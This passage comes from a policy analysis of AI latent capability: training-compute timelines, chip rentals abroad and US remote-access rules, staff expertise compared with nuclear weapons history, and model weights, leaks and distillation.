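| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 145 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 14 days |

The 40 percent figure is somewhat doubtful, and at 20 percent every time in the table doubles. But an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and the 10<sup>15</sup> figure is for 16 bits, so a developer that trained largely in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly halve the times.

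By this measure China passed the chip threshold for the larger run some time ago. A tenth of the chips its companies legally own would finish 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 130 days. King reports that American licences allow each Chinese customer up to 75,000 H200s, Nvidia chips with the H100's speed and more memory. One full allotment would finish the run in a little over six months. Few such sales may have gone through, however. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia stated in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero. A country with 5 percent of the world's chips has enough for one such run, but too few to run many large projects at once, as the American companies do.

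### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is the work before the final run. Developers test data mixtures, model designs and training settings in many smaller runs, most of which yield nothing useful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving customers. It adds that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other laboratories show the same pattern. If that still held in 2025, less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing went into final runs.

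In the worked example, an actor with 100,000 chips that also had to use them for its own experiments would need more than 290 days instead of 145. A follower may need less time, because a leader's published results show which experiments to skip and an experienced team wastes fewer of them. An apparent shortage of chips can therefore be partly a shortage of people who already know what works.

Most chips are also already in use. Epoch's median estimates of the computing that the five largest American developers used in December 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). OpenAI's figure could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Together the five used about 30 percent of the world's stock. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or ranks advertisements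 and posts. OpenAI could roughly double its research computing by cutting off its approximately one billion customers. A government that ordered the switch would cause a similar loss of service, which the public would notice at once.

A large run also needs its chips close together or joined by very fast connections, because thousands of them have to exchange results continuously. Epoch groups all Chinese companies together, so its total of 1.1 million does not represent a cluster that anyone could use for a single run. Many of those chips are Huawei's. Epoch estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing by rated speed, but warns that rated speed may not match real performance. If a Huawei cluster achieved 25 percent utilisation and an Nvidia cluster achieved 40 percent, the 145-day run would take about 230 days on the Huawei cluster.

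Power is simpler to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 need about 100 megawatts, as much as roughly 80,000 American homes use. OpenAI's disclosures give a similar ratio, 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Two years earlier, the power per H100-equivalent was nearly twice as high, which is one reason old chips lose value even while they still work. An actor that already has the electricity saves much more time than one that has only the chips.

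Lastly, chips must be installed and tested before they can train a model. Epoch counts most chips when the maker books the sale, often to a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months after that. King allows three to six months for testing new data centres. For an actor that had to buy its chips first, this delay alone could last as long as the 145-day run. Chips also keep failing after testing. In a cluster of 100,000, something is nearly always broken, so developers save copies of the partly trained model and restart from the latest one. The utilisation figure covers these interruptions, but not a run that produces a bad model and has to start again.

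### The same chips gain capability every year

The computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year, a trend analysts call algorithmic progress. It comes from better methods of choosing training data, designing the model's internal structure and scheduling the training, and an actor benefits only if it learns these methods.

Published estimates disagree on how fast the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. They include yearly gains of about 3 times, about 6 times, and 16 to 60 times. Much of the gap comes from what people measure. The lowest figure tracks the computation a model needs to predict text with a given accuracy. The highest range compares finished models on tests of ability, so it also captures other things that help a later, smaller model match an earlier one, such as better data, extra training after the main run and learning from a stronger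 model's answers. A high figure is therefore the better guide for an actor that follows others, if the tests measure ability fairly. Small models can do well on familiar tests and disappoint elsewhere, which is a reason to distrust the top of the range.

This table shows how each estimate changes the hardest case above, 10,000 H100-equivalents and a model that would need 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with today's methods.

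| Yearly gain | Run started today | Started after one year | Started after two years | Earliest possible finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months | 2.3 years from now |
| 6 times | 4 years | 8 months | 6 weeks | 1.7 years from now |
| 16 times | 4 years | 3 months | 6 days | 1.2 years from now |
| 60 times | 4 years | 24 days | 10 hours | 11 months from now |

The last column accounts for waiting, because an actor facing a long training run can finish sooner by starting later with better methods. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year and a run would take *T* years today, an actor that waits *t* years before starting finishes after *t* + *T*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> years. This total is smallest when the actor waits until the run would take 1/ln *g* years, which is 11 months for threefold yearly progress and 3 months for sixtyfold. With 10,000 chips and threefold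 progress, the fastest plan is to wait 16 months and then train for 11. With 100,000 chips the run is already short, so waiting helps little or not at all.

So the four-year figure is too long on every estimate, even for an actor that never buys another chip. Waiting is also the sensible course for a small holder, but from outside it looks the same as having no plan. A nuclear analyst can assume that a country with a fixed number of centrifuges and a fixed uranium stock has a fixed breakout time, but the time needed to produce a frontier model with a fixed stock of chips falls even if the holder does nothing.

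The three estimates also imply different lifetimes for a limit on computation. A model that needs 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would need only 10<sup>24</sup>, or three days on 10,000 chips, after about five and a half years at threefold annual progress, three and a half at sixfold, and between eighteen months and a little over two years at the highest estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis of AI treaties on this decline, which lets more actors commit violations. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail before the tracking of new chips does.

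The same stock of chips still falls further behind the frontier over time. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later. The original chips could finish a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 140 days, and with newer methods that run would achieve far more than OpenAI could have achieved on them with 2023's methods. But those chips are now only 6 percent of OpenAI's fleet, and the company can use the newer methods on all of it.

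### Training on someone else's chips

An actor without chips can rent them. It sends its program and data to a data centre over the internet, runs the training there and downloads the finished weights. Renting removes most of the delay in assembling chips because the machines are already installed and powered. The provider also bears the cost when the chips go out of date.

OpenAI and Anthropic, among the strongest developers in the world, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Companies that own chips also rent from others. Meta has rented capacity from Google and CoreWeave, and Google now rents some from SpaceX, as does Anthropic.

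Chinese companies have rented computing abroad because American rules stop them from buying the best chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a Japanese provider. Each B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so the deal covers about 35,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 14 months or one of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 8 days. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

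Other cases are based on accusations. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the American government alleged that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access.

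A provider knows the name on the contract, which may be an intermediary's, as well as how many chips the tenant uses, for how many hours, and how much electricity they draw. From the chip count, hours and electricity use, it can tell a long training run on thousands of chips from ordinary use. It does not normally see what the tenant is training or on what data, because customers run their own software and expect confidentiality. Providers have also had little reason to pass on what they do know, and King is not aware of any that reports its Chinese customers' total usage to the public or to the American government. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June, would allow providers to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

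A provider can close the account, which stops the run within minutes. The tenant loses the machines but keeps every copy of the model it has downloaded, including half-trained ones, and can continue training wherever it finds other chips. The American government has noticed this gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, set the terms for selling certain chips to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under those terms, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places, and verify restrictions on remote access and on the transfer of model weights.

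### The American rules on remote access

Until recently, American law controlled the movement of chips across borders, and renting computing power doesn't move any chips. BIS had advised companies that export rules did not cover computing services, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. In October 2023 it banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not state whether the ban covered chips used remotely from China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

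BIS changed course in November 2026 with an interim final rule to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Under its main provision, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s and counts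 22 countries in the embargoed group.

A limit of 750 H100s is low, since Tencent's Japanese contract is more than forty times as large. With 750 H100s, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 13 months and one of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> about 53 years. But algorithmic progress makes the limit less effective over time. The number of H100s needed to match today's 145-day run on 100,000 would fall to 750 after about four and a half years if algorithms improved threefold a year, and after about 14 months if they improved sixtyfold a year.

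BIS adds together the chips in "linked" data centres, meaning ones that share work as a single unit. This is sensible because training one large model requires linked machines. A tenant that rented many small, unlinked clusters might stay under the limit at each one. It couldn't easily use them for a single large training run, but they would work well for experiments and for serving customers, which together take up most of a developer's computing.

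The rule also covers hosts that imported nothing. If the operator of a foreign data centre starts to supply a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even for chips installed long ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that access through an intermediary counts, and that exporters should keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't or can't supply enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is an American company whose supplier files monthly reports. The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January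 2025, which BIS had never enforced, and with it the only American export control on model weights.

Lawyers doubt parts of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over cloud services, which suggests that it may not have had that authority already. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not, and by early December several lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. BIS also maintains that the older rules already applied when a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments contestable, and Carnegie had described the rentals as legal in May. Nvidia will not sell to customers that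 rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

### Does the tenant or the host hold the latent capability?

A tenant can use rented chips immediately, whereas Japan could not quickly use the plutonium it owns in other countries. Whether renting gives the tenant latent capability depends on whether it could finish a training run before the host noticed and acted.

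A tenant clearly has latent capability for a small run. A company with the data, the program and 10,000 rented chips could finish 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over a long weekend and download the weights, faster than any provider or regulator acts. For a 145-day run, the tenant needs the continued consent of the host, the host's government and the government that controls the supply of chips. Such a tenant has a short breakout time in peacetime but may be unable to break out in a crisis, when it would most want to.

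The host holds only some of what is needed to produce a frontier model. Malaysia could seize the data centres on its soil, but it would have no team that had ever trained one. Microsoft, by contrast, has its own researchers, and both it and its tenant OpenAI answer to the same government. Washington can therefore count the computing that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as American latent capability, whichever company owns it, while Beijing can't count the chips that Tencent rents in Japan as Chinese capability in the same way.

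Even so, the United States has less control over rented chips abroad than the new rule suggests. BIS cannot switch off a data centre in Johor or Osaka. Existing hosts with Chinese tenants above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threatens their future orders but not the chips they already run, so it should work better on a provider that plans to keep growing than on one that has all the chips it wants. Within the 90 days, a tenant using 35,000 H100-equivalents could also complete about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a fifth of the example run, and take the weights home.

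## How much of the capability lies in trained staff?

A government that seized a data centre would still need people who could train a model in it. Nuclear history provides some evidence of how much such people matter, because several countries had a bomb design before they had anyone who had built a bomb.

### What a blueprint leaves out

Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it without meeting. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody could. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes these definitions from the Edinburgh social scientists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride from a list of instructions.

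MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. They drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on what designers told them. They concluded that if all design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the skill would be lost when the people who had it died, and in a qualified sense the bomb would be uninvented. Anyone who wanted it back would have to repeat much of the original invention.

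The Manhattan Project physicists who built the first atomic bombs had expected design to be the simple part. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, that the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. Most of the cases below come from that summary or from Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal.

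| Newcomer | What it started with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945 | A sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | Four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the original took |
| Britain, after 1945 | Several scientists who had worked on the American bomb | Longer than the Manhattan Project, and a different design |
| Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, 1952 | All the written knowledge of Los Alamos | Its first two tests failed |
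| Iraq, until 1991 | Key equipment bought abroad | Problems with both material and design still unsolved |
| Pakistan, 1982 | Blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs, reportedly from China | Little gain in speed |

None of these cases isolates the effect of trained staff. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, which would have taken years however good its designers were. Livermore's staff wanted to make weapons unlike those of Los Alamos, with new materials, so some of their trouble came from ambition. Pakistan is the most informative case, because it apparently had both the design and the material, but Dennis relies on news reports and warns that they may be unreliable.

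Still, if the reports are right, a country with enough uranium for a bomb and a drawing of one had most of the learning left to do. A stock of material is therefore a weaker sign of capability than its size suggests. Japan's plutonium determines how many bombs it could fill, but how soon it could finish the first one depends on people with experience that mostly comes from a weapons programme.

Very few people have that experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi counted no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers in the United States, and Dennis puts the number at about 50 even at the height of the Cold War. Dennis says the American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer. The designers ran simulation programs of up to a million lines on the most powerful supercomputers, but they insisted that these did not replace judgement, by which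 they mainly meant a feel for whether a small change to a design would matter.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. Dennis calls missing skill a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He also says that skill can be built into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine to do it.

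### Is training a model a craft?

In one respect, training a model depends much less on craft than building a bomb does, because the method is a computer program. A team that has the program, the data, the settings and similar chips can repeat a run, while a bomb-maker with a perfect drawing must still cast and machine the metal. An AI team can also test an idea on a small model in a few hours, and nobody outside learns if it fails. When one of Livermore's nuclear tests failed and left its tower standing, observers from Los Alamos recorded the attempts to pull it down.

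A newcomer with chips to experiment on can therefore build up experience faster than a weapons designer could, so having chips can partly make up for an initial lack of skill.

Judgement still matters at the largest scale. A method that improves a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, or may make its training unstable, and a developer can make only a few attempts at full size. A researcher who correctly guesses which methods will work at that size is using much the same skill as the weapons designer who can tell which small changes matter.

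Published papers supply much of the rest. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, testified to a US House committee that many Chinese developers release their models' weights with detailed technical reports. Most top American models are closed. DeepSeek, the best known of these Chinese developers, devised a way for a model to relate the words of a long text to one another with less computation, and other Chinese companies such as Z.ai have adopted it.

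American companies also keep secret some facts that would fit on a few pages. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the pace of development at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers, according to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular.

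If Anthropic is right about that, part of a leading developer's advantage is explicit knowledge that it keeps secret. Secrecy protects an advantage less well than tacit skill does, because a departing employee can reveal a secret in one conversation but would need months or years to pass on a skill. The people with the capability are therefore harder to replace in nuclear weapons than in AI, though neither field has a good measure of the difference.

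### DeepSeek

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of a hedge fund that already employed engineers and owned chips. In January 2025 its model R1, built on the earlier V3, startled investors because it came close to the best American models at step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek's papers name the researchers who worked on them, so outsiders can study the team.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Hoover Institution study, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of contributors to DeepSeek's first five papers, counting 223 in all. The first paper had 86 authors. A year later, the V3 paper listed 197, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering and most of the others in data annotation, business or compliance. For comparison, OpenAI's document on its o1 model credits 265 people.

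Only 31 people contributed to all five papers, and the R1 paper names just 18 "core contributors". Author lists record credit, which is an imperfect guide to who knew what. If a group of this size holds the knowledge, that group is about as small as the American pool of bomb designers.

DeepSeek reported that V3 cost about $6 million to train. It said this covered only the final run, but many readers took it as the full cost of developing such a model. At $2 an hour for each chip, $6 million buys three million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips for two months. That is consistent with the 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, that DeepSeek reported using. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the real computing cost near half a billion dollars, about 80 times as much.

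Wages are an additional cost. If each of the 148 researchers and engineers earned $200,000 a year, a figure assumed only to show the scale, two years of wages would come to about $60 million, ten times the cost of the final run.

Both figures help in judging latent capability. Half a billion dollars is closer to what a newcomer must spend to get a team, a cluster and a method that works. The same team then pays six million to repeat the training. An organisation that has already spent the larger sum is at the threshold for models of that class, and needs little money and perhaps two months of computing to train another.

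Zegart and Johnston established affiliations for 201 of the team's authors, and 111 of them had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for a single year. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that extends the count to seven papers and 356 authors. In the update, 53.5 percent had purely Chinese careers, compared with about 55 percent in the first count, and 70.3 percent of those who had moved between countries ended up in China.

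The two studies are less reliable about individuals than about the overall pattern. They rely on OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and some entries seem to confuse one person with another, since they place current DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. Automatic matching easily merges people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston also use citations to dispute the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with novices, but this argument is only partly convincing. DeepSeek's median author had 249 citations, fewer than the 338 for OpenAI's, although the median for the group of 31 was 501.

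In the 2026 update, only ten of that inner group's 31 members had purely Chinese careers, while more than half of the whole pool of researchers had never left China. Foreign experience therefore seems to have been more common at the centre of the project.

Even with these caveats, trained staff do not seem to be China's main shortage. Chan thinks Chinese developers trail the best American models by several months or more, mainly because of their limited access to chips and capital. Some have trained their models on the outputs of American models, but he does not think this accounts for the developers' progress, since American researchers recognise original work in their papers.

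### How skill moves, and how states try to hold it

Hiring is the surest way to move tacit knowledge. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually had to hire a student of its inventor, despite the papers his group had published. Iran apparently did the same when it brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about fast detonators.

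The Carnegie Endowment noted in December 2025 that five or ten years earlier, a Chinese researcher who wanted to work on frontier AI had few chances to do so at home. Chinese companies now train frontier models, so that researcher can do the work without moving abroad or working in a second language.

Fuchs's bomb sketch shows the limits of stolen documents. A stolen training program would be more useful because its new owner could run it, but it would not come with the people who know why each setting has its value. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials have each accused the other side of stealing the capabilities of domestic models.

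China has gone furthest in trying to keep skilled people from leaving. It has restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state firms for years, and early in 2026 it extended the practice to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By late September, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval for even a short trip abroad. Bloomberg's sources are unnamed, and the responsible ministry did not comment.

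Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

Beijing has since turned to the other channels:

- On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that for frontier models the licence would cover weights, source code and architecture designs. A model would count as frontier if it had at least two trillion parameters (weights), took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train or stood in the top ten of a leaderboard.
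- On 1 December stricter rules on Chinese investment abroad came into force. One aim is to stop critical technology and skilled people from leaving with the money, according to a consultancy cited by Singh, in *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows*. The best-known recent case went the other way: Meta bought the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion, and Beijing ordered it to undo the deal.

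The October list is still a proposal. Comments closed on 15 November, and exporters have to register affected transfers in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Registration applies to sales, licensing and changes of control, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that the ministries are using it to collect data before they decide what to license. Colville thinks it is still unclear whether the licences will be just paperwork or real control over open-weight models.

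If they turn out to be effective, they will hurt China too. Chinese developers learn from one another's technical reports, and it is hard to share a report with them without American developers reading it as well.

The travel limits have a similar drawback. Bloomberg notes that they may push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before Beijing considers them important enough to stop. Li, an analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects the well-connected to keep moving despite both countries' restrictions, while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. China's restrictions, however, apply first to the well-connected.

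The United States relies much more on attracting people than on keeping them. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* warns that recent limits on Chinese students and researchers could hurt American research more than Chinese research. Western governments already vet people with security clearances, but the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* calls it unthinkable that they would restrict travel as China has.

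### Can a model do the work of the staff?

This assumes that the scarce skill is in people, but AI companies have begun to claim otherwise. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company had put the share below 1 percent in February. However, Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and humans still supervise the work Claude leads.

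METR's study is the best outside check so far. It found that by October Anthropic was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to using AI in research and development, but stresses that this share is very uncertain.

If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without it, so the models make it roughly 1.6 times as fast. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.1. Even 2.1 is far below the twelvefold gain some employees reported in informal polls. The two figures may be consistent, because a researcher who writes code twelve times faster still waits for chips, results and colleagues.

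METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous work, though it saw signs that this could change soon. Its estimate may be too high because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, but further automation could soon make it too low. Readers also have to trust METR more than usual, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.

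A speed-up inside Anthropic is little evidence of what an actor with chips but no team could do. Anthropic's models work alongside people who can tell a good idea from a bad one. The 1.6-fold speed-up multiplies those people's output, so an actor without such staff would gain nothing from it. The bomb designers likewise found their million-line programs very useful to people who already had judgement.

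A strong model can still help an inexperienced team by explaining published methods, writing much of the training program and finding errors in it. It probably can't yet supply judgement about large training runs. That judgement matters most for an actor that wants to match the frontier, and much less for one that wants to reproduce last year's model from a published recipe.

The polymerase chain reaction is the precedent for the more dramatic outcome, in which the skill moves into the tool. If the models' share of the work keeps growing as Anthropic reports, access to a strong model becomes a form of staff. The formula for time to capability has a single term for chips and staff, set by whichever takes longer to obtain. Suppose an actor has its chips installed but needs two years to assemble a team, about as long as DeepSeek took from its founding to R1. Models that halved that time would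 bring it a year closer to its target without anyone shipping a chip or crossing a border.

If an organization used Claude over the internet to do the work of research staff, Anthropic could cut off its access, and its research capacity would shrink the same day. Travel restrictions would also protect less, since a government could keep every engineer at home while a model that does part of their work was on sale abroad. The models also need chips to run on, so an actor with few chips would have to choose between using them to run the models and using them for experiments.

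## What does a copy of a model's weights give its holder?

An organisation with a copy of Claude's weights could run the model without Anthropic's continued consent, which it needs when it uses Claude over the internet. It would also have skipped the training run and most of the experiments before it. Developers publish some models' weights for anyone to download, and a few sets of weights have leaked. An actor that can't get a copy either way can still train its own model to imitate a stronger one by using the stronger model's answers, a method called distillation.

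### Published, leaked and distilled models

Holders of an open-weight model can run it privately and adapt it, and the developer can't change or withdraw their copy. One of the leading open-weight releases of 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Customers could use it over the internet from 16 July, and Moonshot published the weights about ten days later. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, described it as the world's largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied on open-weight models to fend off an attack on its systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

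The best-known leak involved Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. In June, two American senators demanded an explanation from Meta. The leaked copies were unusual for only a few months, because in July Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for most commercial uses.

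Distillation takes more work. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, keeps the answers (with the reasoning, if the service shows it) and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the terms of service. The distiller never gets the stronger model's weights, and it must already have a reasonably good model of its own and the chips to train it.

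In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with it. Chan notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also documented campaigns that spread their requests over many accounts to hide where they came from. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) lists distillation, talent and gaps in the export controls among the main reasons Chinese developers have stayed close. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the paper argues for tighter controls on them, so its view of how much distillation matters warrants some caution.

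The accused companies appear to have said little in public. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the total would be 32 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its earlier model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, nearly 500 times as many, according to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Distilled text on this scale can't replace the main training run, but it could be a large share of the much smaller set of examples that developers later use to teach a model to reason or write programs.

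### How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

The published weights are seldom those of the strongest model. Analysts express the shortfall as a lag, by taking an open model's test score and finding out when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in one number, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further comparisons on narrower skills. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis. Two government bodies run tests of their own, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British results are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

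| Source and date | Skill | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
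| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | Best open models | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.2 appears in the table three times, with lags from 3.4 to 7 months, so the choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of model. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also simulates attacks on whole computer networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these simulations, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

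Epoch AI's four-month estimate is imprecise. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Each score also has a wide margin of error. Epoch puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 points but considers anything from 148.4 to 159.3 plausible, and the top of that range equals the score of the best closed model of the same month.

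Some critics think benchmarks make open models look better than they are. A developer can train on questions that resemble those in a public benchmark, or on the questions themselves, and companies trying to prove they have caught up have a strong reason to do so. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by people who run their own benchmark, compared public benchmarks with ones whose questions are private. Open models trailed on both, but the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's figure of four months, the true lag is nearer eight, which is also CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A smaller error exaggerates the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, which may run them less well than the developer would.

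Kimi K3 is a good test of the objection because its reputation rested on public rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the latest American models in a ranking of front-end coding, which means programming what users see on a website. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the document published with the weights, compares the model with its rivals on about 40 benchmarks. The model is roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work (88.3 against 88.8) and well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a hard general-knowledge exam (43.5 against 53.3).

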